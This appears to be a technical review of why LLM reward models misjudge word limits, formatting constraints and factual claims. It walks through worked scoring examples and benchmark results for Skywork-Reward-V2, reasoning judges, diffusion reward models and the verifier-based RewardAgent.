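The two reward models' accuracy falls almost to chance when a single constraint separates the responses, and GPT-4o, a general model given only a judging prompt, declines nearly as much. Rare training on such pairs could explain the reward models' decline. But a response that breaks several constraints may also be easier to recognise as worse, which would explain the decline in all three models.

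One remedy is to build preference pairs that target individual constraints. Lambert describes prompting a model once with a constraint and once without it, then using the response that follows the constraint as the chosen one. *MuSC* (2025) splits a complex instruction into separate constraints, drops some of them, and uses the response to the reduced instruction as the rejected one. The two responses in each pair answer different prompts, so they may also differ in ways unrelated to the constraints.

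One experiment suggests that such pairs don't need human labels. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) trained a reward model on 14,058 automatically labelled samples built around constraints. Training with manual labels instead did not significantly improve accuracy. This comparison tested only the labels. A direct test of coverage would train the same reward model once on ordinary pairs and once on an equal number of single-constraint pairs.

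### One number lets polish outweigh a violation

Peng and colleagues say reward models neglect correctness partly because the Bradley–Terry model has limited capacity. In *FLAME*, a study of how alignment training affects factual accuracy, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) call reliance on a single number "one possible reason" why standard training increases false claims. Neither team isolates this cause in an experiment, but arithmetic shows how it could have this effect.

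Take the penicillin request again, and invent a score that rates polish and detail from 0 to 4:

score = 0.5 × polish + 0.5 × detail − 0.25 × broken constraints − 0.5 × false claims

| Response | Polish | Detail | Broken constraints | False claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

All three of A's errors lower its score, but A still beats B, with a predicted probability of 0.73. If w is the weight on each broken constraint and the other weights stay the same, A scores 2.5 − 2w and B still scores 1.0. B therefore wins once w exceeds 0.75, three times its original value. At w = 1.25, B leads by one point.

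A higher weight can still fail on a subtler case. Suppose A gives the correct date and has three bullets, but runs to 85 words. It scores 3.0 − w, so B wins only if w exceeds 2.0. Polish and detail together can add at most 4.0 points, so only a weight above 4.0 guarantees that they can't make up for a violation. With that weight, an excellent 61-word answer scores below a nearly useless 60-word one. That ranking is right if an online form cuts off the 61st word, but it makes little sense if the user just wanted something short.

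A single score can prioritize constraints if it gives them enough weight, and a flexible reward model could in principle learn different weights for different requests. When the score is used to rank responses, the problems attributed to compressing several qualities into one number mostly come from the labels and pairs from which the model learns its weights. But a single score hides those weights, which makes a bad weight harder to notice and correct.

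*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted an additive score over a list of named behaviours to preferences from Gemma, an open Google model that judged responses by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weights were visible, the researchers could see this, and they refitted the score so that undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights. The new score was less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

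Separate scores also need sensible weights. Lin and colleagues added a factuality reward, the share of a response's claims supported by retrieved evidence, and used it to build extra preference pairs for requests that call for facts. They also changed the earlier fine-tuning data. With both changes, their policy scored 5.6 points higher than the standard one on FActScore, which measures the share of correct claims in biographies.

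In a later re-test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that the original model's responses scored higher on FLAME's reward than those of the model trained with FLAME. Another method, FactGRPO, combines a factuality term with a relevance term but gives factuality too much weight, the opposite of the error in the penicillin example. Its reward therefore rises when a response adds true claims that have nothing to do with the question.

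### Counting in a single pass is unreliable

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. GPT-4o's tokeniser, for example, splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". A generic reward model also has to score a response in a single pass, so it cannot write down a running count.

In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words and answer without explanation. GPT-4o did best, with mistakes in 17% of the words, and most of the models made mistakes in more than half.

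Tokenisation explains only part of this. Errors correlated weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30) and more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). The models could usually recognise letters but had trouble counting them. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) also casts doubt on tokenisation as the cause, because none of its methods of altering words to expose their characters helped every model.

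Counting words is also hard for language models. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested 11 models, and every one was at least 95% accurate on texts of one or two words. At ten words, average accuracy was below 20%.

A model may encode the right count and still fail to use it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on counting letters that occur one, two or three times in a word. The models' accuracy in a single pass was close to the 33% expected from guessing. But simple classifiers could read the count from the models' internal states, and the paper traced the failure to components in the last layers that lowered the probability of the correct answer. A reward model usually computes its score from the last layer, so it may lose the count in the same way. However, reward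 training can change those layers, and none of these four studies tested a reward model.

Poor counting explains small violations of a word limit better than large ones. A reward model that cannot count exactly may confuse 61 words with 60, but 85 words is well over the limit. Singhal and colleagues found strong correlations between score and length, which show that reward models register approximate length. When a reward model scores the 85-word response higher, it probably has enough information to detect that the response is too long but hasn't learned to compare that length with the limit in the prompt.

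Reasoning models, which can write out a count before answering, do somewhat better. On the IFBench pairs that differ in a single constraint, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 64.6%, ten points higher than GPT-4o. Counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in other ways and some of the constraints concern style or content.

### A reward model cannot check facts it never learned

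If two responses differ only in the year a village church was built, and the reward model's weights contain no information about which year is correct, any difference in their scores will be unrelated to the truth. Over many such pairs, the model will be right about half the time. Training on ordinary preference pairs doesn't help unless they happen to contain the missing fact.

Long, specialised answers contain many such claims. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, built pairs by having a language model answer the same question with and without a relevant document, and treated the answer written with the document as correct. These are some of the accuracies of evaluators without tools, in per cent:

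| Evaluator | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 45.2 | 55.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70.0 | 48.2 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 as judge | 74.6 | 49.2 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge | 75.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 |

The reward model performs close to chance in all three subjects. The LLM judges do much better on Wikipedia topics, which probably appeared often in their training data, than on science and medicine. Both results fit the knowledge argument.

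DeepSeek scored 33% on medicine, which is so far below chance that it suggests a systematic preference for the answers written without a document. DeepSeek may prefer their style. Some labels may also be wrong, since an answer written from memory can be accurate. Access to tools raised the general models' averages by only 2 to 9 points. A generative reward model called RM-R1 gained 14 points without tools, after training on 27,000 pairs made in the same way. It may have learned to recognise how answers based on a document are written, which is easier than checking whether they are true.

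The knowledge limit could also explain why judging accuracy closely matches answering accuracy on JudgeBench, and why reward models had trouble with unprompted mistakes in the tests by Malik and colleagues. When a model makes a mistake without being prompted to, a reward model trained on similar data may have learned the same false claim.

A reward model that lacks a fact could still reward an honest admission of doubt. Fein and colleagues found some of the information needed for this inside the models. They averaged the difference between the internal states for hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the model computed its score. Afterwards, each of the five models scored direct answers higher on questions where it ranked the content correctly, and hedged answers higher where it ranked the content wrongly. The original bias towards confidence had hidden this difference.

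Giving the evaluator more knowledge does not guarantee a more truthful model. Lin and colleagues used DPO to train a model to write biographies. The chosen responses were based on retrieved documents, and the rejected ones were the model's own. The chosen responses were more accurate, so the labels were mostly right, yet the model's FActScore fell from 35.7 to 23.5. When the team instead chose the more accurate of the model's own responses, the score rose from 37.9 to 41.6. They suggest that the first method taught the model to state details it didn't know.

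### Which causes explain which failures

| Cause | Constraints | Facts | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Weak explanation, since annotators noticed format errors | Strong explanation, especially for confident answers | More time and better sources for annotators, or labels from automatic checks |
| Coverage | Plausible main cause, without a direct test | Probably contributes when responses differ in one claim | Pairs that differ in a single constraint or claim |
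| Compression | Violations lose to polish if their weight is low | False claims lose in the same way | Separate scores with weights that people can inspect and set |
| Computation | Explains errors about exact counts | Little effect | Code, or a written count before the verdict |
| Knowledge | Little effect on hard constraints | Strong explanation for obscure claims | Retrieval, and credit for admitting doubt |

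The two Skywork models built on Llama-3.1-8B score 24 points apart on constraints. Compression and the limits of a single pass apply to both models, so they cannot explain the gap. It more likely comes from a difference in training data.

The penicillin example also suggests that training is part of the problem. Response A is 25 words over the limit, which is noticeable without an exact count, and the year 1928 appears in any encyclopedia. A reward model that prefers A probably has most of the information it needs but has learned to give it too little weight.

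## Can more data, larger models or reasoning repair the reward model itself?

Cleaner preference data has reduced reward models' bias towards style and improved their detection of factual errors. It has also produced the best constraint score among the generic reward models on RewardBench 2, although the same data helped another model of the same size much less. Larger models are better at judging facts but hardly any better at judging constraints. Reasoning helps most with problems a judge can work out, which can include counting words but not recalling an obscure date.

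### How Skywork-Reward-V2 cleaned its data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Language models wrote the prompts or responses in more than 99% of the pairs. They used the standard reward model design and trained only with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, language models described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what the user would want, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators checked a small share of the pairs. For factual questions, they had to use a search engine, and for code, they had a language model run it. They could consult language models on anything but had to make the final decision themselves.

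In each round, the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. They then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs retrieved was:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

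A mistake therefore added eight new pairs, a hesitant correct answer (p = 0.6) added four, and a confident correct answer (p = 0.95) added one. Several language models voted on the new pairs' labels, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human review. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges.

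Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 human labels for 26 million training pairs.

The team's experiments suggest that this checking mattered more than the amount of data. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

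Another experiment varied the information and tools given to annotators. The initial reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. Labels from language models alone added only 0.1 points, while labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. Giving annotators the written descriptions as well raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines and language models raised it to 74.2. These results fit the evidence that annotators overlook errors in confident answers, and show that better information and tools can fix part of the problem.

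### What the cleaned data changed

On RewardBench 2, the newer Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scores about 15 points higher on factuality and 24 points higher on constraints than the older one built on the same base model. An experimental version, also trained on the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reached 87.9% on factuality and 67.8% on constraints, although its gain over the newer model on constraints amounts to only two or three of the 160 items.

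The bias towards style also shrank. These are RM-Bench results across all its subjects, in per cent:

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 42.1 | 71.9 | 88.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

The simple model of style and correctness used earlier gives *a* ≈ 0.9 for correctness and *b* ≈ 1.1 to 1.3 for style for the first of these, so an elaborate style changed the score slightly more than being correct did. For the last, *a* ≈ 2.9 and *b* ≈ 0.5 to 1.1, so correctness affected the score roughly three to five times as much as style. A single score can therefore weight correctness well above style if the training labels do.

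On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the new Llama-based model scores 76.6%, compared with 67.5% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Part of the difference arises because LLM judges are scored more strictly. The result is still surprising, because an 8-billion-parameter model probably stores fewer facts about law and chemistry than o3-mini does. The Llama-based model may have learned what GPT-4o's wrong answers tend to look like, and it may also have seen similar questions in training. Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, and later repeated the check with shorter runs, but both checks could miss a reworded question. Such overlap is less of a concern for RewardBench 2, because most of its prompts had never been public before.

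The Qwen3-8B model trained on the same 26 million pairs scores only 49.1% on constraints, 17 points below the Llama model. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new training produced a large improvement over the older Llama model, but the Qwen result shows that the same data doesn't improve every model equally.

It is also unclear which pairs improved the Llama model's handling of constraints. The retrieval step can find more examples of a weakness only if the pool contains them, and the team's 12 task categories don't separate requests with precise constraints from other requests. Still, if just one pair in a thousand isolated a constraint, the training set would contain 26,000 such pairs. The team reports the curation experiments only as averages across benchmarks, so they don't show which step raised the constraint score.

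### Training data and base models under controlled conditions

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models to separate the effects of the data from those of the base model, the language model from which the training starts. They used two datasets. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the older Skywork set has 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. These are the best results for reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

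| Training data | Factuality | Constraints | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

"Focus" tests whether a reward model prefers a response that answers the user's actual question. The Skywork data helped most with focus and safety, and the Tulu data helped most with factuality.

The Tulu data's advantage on factuality ranges from 8.5 to 12.9 points across the five smaller base models in this comparison. Some of it may reflect agreement with GPT-4o rather than with the facts, because GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and helped label the factuality test.

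The base model mattered most in mathematics, where reward models built on Qwen did especially well. On factuality, the data mattered more than the base model. With both datasets combined, reward models built on the five base models scored between 73.3% and 76.4%, a much smaller difference than the one between the scores from the two datasets.

Neither dataset solved the constraint problem. The best model from each of the 18 combinations of data and base model scored between 31.9% and 45.0% on constraints. The Tulu data did better than the Skywork data with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, slightly worse with the three base models from the Tulu family, and equally well with Qwen.

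Building the reward model on a model already trained to follow instructions may help a little. Reward models built on the instruction-trained versions of Llama and Qwen both scored 44.4% on constraints, while those built on the plain versions, trained only to continue text, both scored 36.2%. Each gap is 13 items out of 160, so neither is conclusive alone, but training a model to follow instructions may also make it better at detecting responses that break them.

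### Larger models

The clearest tests of size keep the training data and the model family fixed. In this table, B stands for billions of parameters, and the scores are again from RewardBench 2, in per cent:

| Base model and change in size | Training data | Factuality | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 58.2 → 79.8 | 40.0 → 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B to 3B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 60.9 → 76.2 | 45.6 → 45.6 |
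| Tulu 3 SFT, 8B to 70B | Tulu and older Skywork | 73.3 → 80.8 | 38.8 → 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B to 70B | Tulu and older Skywork | 74.3 → 81.3 | 44.4 → 41.9 |

Factuality scores rise with model size in every comparison. This fits the knowledge explanation, since a larger model can store more facts. Constraint scores rise only among the small Qwen models. The drops at 70 billion parameters are within the margin of error, but they make a large real gain unlikely.

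In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested model size and data together on a larger scale. They built 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair had two answers to the same question, and they treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on test sets from other sources.

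The results differed by type of test:

- **Planted errors.** Models of every size improved steadily at detecting factual errors that GPT-4o had inserted on request. The loss followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion.
- **Objective questions.** The six tests covered coding, mathematics, knowledge and constraints. The smallest model improved on none of them. The middle one improved slightly on constraints and on one coding test but got worse on some harder tests. The largest improved on all six.
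- **Subjective preferences.** No model kept improving on tests based on the overall preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

Style explains part of the failure on subjective preferences. The reward models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, but some of the people and models that labelled the tests still favoured them. A reward model can therefore get better at judging substance without agreeing more often with human preferences.

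The training curves also show that more data weakens the preference for length. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer won but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one won. With more data, accuracy stayed roughly the same when the longer answer won and slowly rose when the shorter one did. This fits the finding that reward models learn length first because it is easy, and it suggests that models trained on small datasets learn little else.

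Wang, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum data. These are pairwise accuracies after an adjustment for length and formatting, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier results on the same tests:

| Training pairs | Constraints (IFEval), 7B → 72B | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 7B → 72B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 | 58.8 → 59.2 | 63.6 → 70.2 |
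| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 57.4 → 60.6 | 65.6 → 72.4 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 62.1 → 64.3 | 68.0 → 79.0 |

A tenfold increase in model size added 7 to 11 points on knowledge but at most about 3 on constraints. Training first on the forum votes added another 1 to 4 points on constraints for the 72-billion-parameter model, but left the smaller model's score almost unchanged or slightly lower. The best resulting constraint score was 65.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

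### Judges that reason before scoring

Generative reward models such as DeepSeek-GRM, RRM and RM-R1, all from 2025, can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. For the penicillin request, such a model could note the 60-word limit, number the words in each response and compare the totals.

Reinforcement learning trains all three. The model reads a prompt with two or more responses, writes a judgement and receives a reward if its verdict matches the label. They differ in what comes before the verdict:

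- **DeepSeek-GRM** writes principles that suit the request, criticises each response by them and gives each a score. Its developers first fine-tuned it on judgements of this form. At the time of use it can produce several judgements and add up the scores, and a second model can discard judgements that look unreliable.
- **RM-R1** first decides whether the request is a chat or a reasoning task. For chat it writes a list of criteria, and for reasoning it solves the problem itself before looking at the responses. Some versions first learn from reasoning written by stronger models.
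- **RRM** receives no examples of good reasoning and develops its own during reinforcement learning.

This training leaves two of the old causes in place. It rewards the judge for agreeing with the annotators' label, even if they preferred a polished response that broke the word limit. It also scores only the verdict, so a judge that miscounts the words but picks the right response gets the same reward as one that counts correctly.

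In published scores, reward models that reason show no clear advantage over well-trained ordinary ones. On the correctness part of PPE, which averages five tasks including IFEval and MMLU-Pro, Liu and colleagues list the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM at 60.4%, or 63.2% with a second model as a filter. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 68.3%. On RM-Bench, the two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 score 79.1% and 83.9%, while the Llama-based Skywork model scores 92.8%. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison mainly shows that good data can outweigh reasoning.

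Comparing one model at different reasoning settings is a cleaner test. In the JudgeBench results that Liu and colleagues list, moving o3-mini from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its accuracy by 20 points on reasoning questions and by 17 on coding. On knowledge questions it gained only 4.5 points, or seven more correct verdicts out of 154, which could be chance.

Constraints should be closer to the coding case, because the judge has all the information it needs to check them. Yet o3-mini chose the wrong response in more than a third of the pairs that differ in a single constraint, perhaps because a judge asked for an overall verdict may never do the counting needed to check a constraint.

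### A distribution of scores instead of one

*Diffusion Reward Models*, by Wang, He and colleagues, changes the part of the reward model that produces the score. An existing 7.5-billion-parameter reward model, with fixed weights, reads the prompt and response. An added network with about 12 million parameters then refines random numbers into a possible score in ten steps. It does this 32 times and averages the results. One version, trained on 569,000 rated examples, scores 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The other, trained on 273,000 preference pairs, produces a single score.

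The range of scores carries information about human disagreement that one overall score cannot represent. On responses that several people had rated, the model was more likely to produce separate clusters of scores when the ratings disagreed strongly.

But the design does little for constraints or facts. The two versions average 65.6% and 65.7% on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5% for ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model trained on the same 569,000 examples. The paper reports only overall averages for that benchmark. PPE tests constraints and knowledge separately, and both versions score two or three points higher than ArmoRM on constraints and about the same on knowledge. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, they score about 55%, more than 20 points below the Llama-based Skywork model.

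These results make sense because the added network receives only the final internal state of a model that has already processed the response. If that state contains neither the word count nor the year a church was built, sampling 32 scores cannot supply them. Going from one sample to 32 raised the 19-attribute version from 56.5% to 65.6% on RewardBench 2. But ArmoRM reaches 66.5% with a single calculation, so much of that gain probably comes from averaging out noise that the sampling introduced.

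Wang, He and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not match the strongest open models with a single score.

### Exact counts and unfamiliar facts

Better labels and more pairs can teach a reward model that a word limit matters, but they don't give it a reliable way to tell 60 words from 61 in a single pass. Even the experimental Skywork model trained on the full 40 million pairs fails on about a third of the constraint items. Many of those items don't require counting, so the failures can't all be due to miscounting.

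A reasoning judge can write down its count as it goes, so it doesn't have to count in a single pass, but it can still make mistakes. If it numbers each word correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will count an 85-word response without error about 92% of the time. It also has to write a few hundred tokens for each response, and reinforcement learning may require it to score hundreds of thousands of responses.

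Factual accuracy has a different limit, which is that the reward model can't look anything up when it scores an answer. The Skywork annotators looked facts up, but the reward model receives only the resulting labels. If they confirmed that penicillin dates from 1928, the model may learn that date, but the label doesn't help it check a different fact in the next answer. A larger model will know more such facts in advance, but even it can't know about changes that happened after its training data was collected, such as who currently holds an office.

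## How are specialised verifiers combined into one reward, and how well does it work?

A reward model that scores an answer in one pass lacks checks such as a word count or a web search. RewardAgent, a system that Peng and colleagues released in February 2025, adds such checks to an ordinary reward model's score. In its developers' tests, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 72.5%. Two other groups later re-ran it with newer language models. One tested constraints separately and found a gain there. Both found that on two general benchmarks the language model did better judging answers on its own than as part of RewardAgent.

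### An earlier reward model with tools

Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model called Themis to use seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and Google search. Before scoring an answer, Themis writes out whether it needs a tool, calls the tool, reads the result and writes a rationale. A final layer converts all of this into one number. Themis is trained with the usual loss on preference pairs and is also trained to write the tool calls and rationales.

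Themis ranked 93.3% of its test pairs correctly, compared with 75.6% for a reward model built on the same base model without tools. Most of the gain came from a few tools. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9% on translation questions, but fell from 72.4% to 64.9% on questions that needed Google search. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, and GPT-4 had written many of the wrong answers, so the average gain may not hold for ordinary requests.

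### How RewardAgent checks two answers

RewardAgent adds a router and two verifier agents to an existing reward model, ArmoRM. These additions need no further training, whereas Themis had to learn to use its tools. The stronger version of RewardAgent uses GPT-4o mini for every language-model step. A cheaper version uses Llama 3 8B, with a separate 7-billion-parameter model to write code.

The router reads the request and a short description of each agent, then selects the agents to run. Its prompt calls for a constraint check if the request sets constraints such as length, keywords or format, and for a factuality check if the response might contain claims about the world. The penicillin request needs both. Skipping unnecessary agents saves computation and avoids errors from checks that don't apply.

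The constraint agent first lists the hard constraints, here "at most 60 words" and "exactly three bullet points". For each one, it writes a Python function that receives a response and returns true or false. If a function crashes, the agent sends the code and the error message back to the language model for repair. It then runs the functions on each response and averages the results. Response A, with 85 words and four bullets, scores 0, and Response B scores 1. The repair step doesn't catch code that runs but checks the wrong thing. For example, a function that looks only for round bullets would fail a response that marks its bullets with hyphens.

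The factuality agent compares the two responses, which takes far fewer searches than checking every claim in both. It first looks for the most important contradiction, which here is 1938 against 1928. Next, it writes a query such as "When did Alexander Fleming discover penicillin?" and gathers evidence from Google or from the language model's own knowledge. Finally, the language model scores both responses using that evidence.

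This shortcut can miss errors. If A also gave a wrong year for Fleming's Nobel Prize and B didn't mention the prize, the responses would not contradict each other on that point, so the agent might never look it up. A long answer usually makes more claims that a short one doesn't address, so the shortcut could favour long answers.

### Adding up the scores

The final reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y)

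Here x is the request, y is the response, r_RM is the reward model's score, and a_i is the score from verifier agent i. The sum covers only the agents the router chose. Peng and colleagues set the weights λ and w_i all to 1.

In the penicillin example, the reward model gave A 2.0 and B 1.0. If the factuality agent gives A 0 and B 1, the totals are:

A: 2.0 + 0 + 0 = 2.0

B: 1.0 + 1 + 1 = 3.0

B now wins by one point. But this result depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Multiplying all of them by ten would leave its ranking of responses, and therefore its benchmark accuracy, exactly as before. It would also reverse the outcome here:

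| Reward model's scores multiplied by | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | B |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |
| 10 | 20.0 | 12.0 | A |

The two agents can add at most 2 points to B's score, so B wins only if the reward model prefers A by less than 2. Some reward models give much larger scores than those in this example. Li and colleagues plot their models' average scores on an axis that runs from −20 to 30. On such a scale, two agents that each return a value between 0 and 1 would seldom change a ranking.

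Peng and colleagues don't report the range of ArmoRM's scores, but their results suggest it is narrow. Many of their test pairs differ in only one of three to five constraints, so the constraint agent often favours the correct response by only a fraction of a point. RewardAgent still ranked many more of these pairs correctly than ArmoRM did, which would be unlikely if ArmoRM's scores for similar responses usually differed by several points.

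Averaging the constraint results makes each broken constraint count for less when there are more constraints, although the user may care just as much about each. Breaking one of two lowers the reward by half a point, and breaking one of five lowers it by a fifth of a point. If A had the right date and three bullets and broke only the word limit, it would score 2.0 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 and beat B even on the original scale.

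The scale of the factuality score is also unclear. The paper describes it as an integer from 0 to 1, but the prompt in its appendix specifies a scale of 1 to 10 for the language model. If RewardAgent added the 1-to-10 scores directly, two answers could differ by up to 9 points on factuality but by at most 1 on constraints. If the reward model rated both answers equally, one with a factuality score of 8 would then beat one with a 6 even if it broke every hard constraint.

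Averaging the raw scores of many reward models can work much worse than using a single good one. A later study, *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested combinations of 50 reward models on about 400 items from RewardBench 2. The best single model passed 87.2% of the items, and picking a model at random for each item gave 78.4%. Averaging the raw scores of the top two models gave 87.4%, but averaging all 50 gave only 51.5%. Differences in scale probably explain part of this drop, because a few models with large scores can outweigh all the others. The pass rule may explain another part. The team converted the scores into probabilities and required the correct response to receive more than half of the total, so an average could rank that response first and still fail the item.

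One could divide each reward model's scores by their typical spread before adding them, but someone would still have to choose the weights. Another approach is to require every check to pass. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses two verifier agents for mathematics, one that works forward through a solution and one that works backward. It averages the agents' confidence scores to choose among several solutions, but when deciding whether a solution needs revision, it accepts the solution only if both agents judge it correct. Requiring every check to pass would reject Response A whatever the reward model's scale, but it would not rank two responses that both fail, and a single faulty check could reject a good response.

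### How much accuracy the agents added

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the factual part of RM-Bench, the 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench and their own IFBench (pairs). The overall score is the mean of the four columns before it, in per cent:

| Evaluator | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | IFBench (pairs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 56.5 |
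| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 77.5 | 25.1 | 59.1 | 61.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 56.1 | 45.9 |
| o3-mini as judge | 76.0 | 38.6 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 72.5 |

The stronger version of RewardAgent scored 16 points higher than ArmoRM and almost 27 points higher than GPT-4o mini used as a plain judge. A reward model with 70 billion parameters did no better than ArmoRM, so size alone would not have produced this gain. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, came within four points of RewardAgent overall and beat it on JudgeBench.

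Accuracy rose most in RM-Bench's hard setting, from 34.6% to 60.2%. The wrong answer in this setting has the more elaborate style, so the gain suggests that the factuality score often outweighed ArmoRM's bias toward elaborate style. The Llama version also improved there, but it stayed close to chance on JudgeBench.

On IFBench (pairs), RewardAgent ranked 56 more pairs correctly than ArmoRM. Pairs whose rejected response broke one constraint account for 49 of these, and accuracy on them rose from 59.5% to 78.0%. Accuracy rose by only three points when the rejected response broke two constraints.

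To find out what the agents contributed, Peng and colleagues replaced each one with a single step, in which GPT-4o mini scored the response directly. These are the results in per cent, with the two RM-Bench settings averaged:

| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RewardAgent | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Factuality agent replaced by one score | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
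| Constraint agent replaced by one score | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Both agents replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

Replacing either agent with direct scores from GPT-4o mini removed most or all of the gain on the benchmark that agent was meant for and had little effect on the other kind of benchmark. With both agents replaced, the system scored almost the same as ArmoRM alone on RM-Bench and four points lower on IFBench (pairs). Adding GPT-4o mini's direct scores to ArmoRM's did not produce the improvement, so it came from the agents' procedures.

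### Web search and the noise in the results

RewardAgent did slightly worse when its factuality agent used Google instead of the language model's memory. Its overall score fell from 72.5% to 70.3% for the GPT-4o mini version and from 63.2% to 62.5% for the Llama version. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading text.

Most of the loss in the GPT-4o mini version came from JudgeBench, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 60.7%, a difference of about 12 pairs. In the Llama version, search raised the JudgeBench score by two points and lowered both RM-Bench scores. With so few questions, this is weak evidence that search reduces accuracy. The effect of search also depends on the type of question. GPT-4o had inserted the RM-Bench errors on request, and a similar model may recognise them from memory. In JudgeBench, a search result rarely answers a difficult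 exam question.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite with more specialised questions when they tested OPENREWARD, their search-using judge. Search tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost nine points, with most of the gain in science and medicine. This fits the idea that search helps most when the judge doesn't already know the answer.

The search experiment also shows how much scores on the small test sets can vary. Looking up facts should hardly affect whether RewardAgent notices a broken constraint. But with search, the GPT-4o mini version's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 80.5% on pairs with two violations and fell from 78.7% to 68.1% on pairs with three or more. These changes amount to only 15 and 5 pairs, and the overall IFBench (pairs) score changed by only one point. The gain on the single-violation pairs, the largest subset, is also large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

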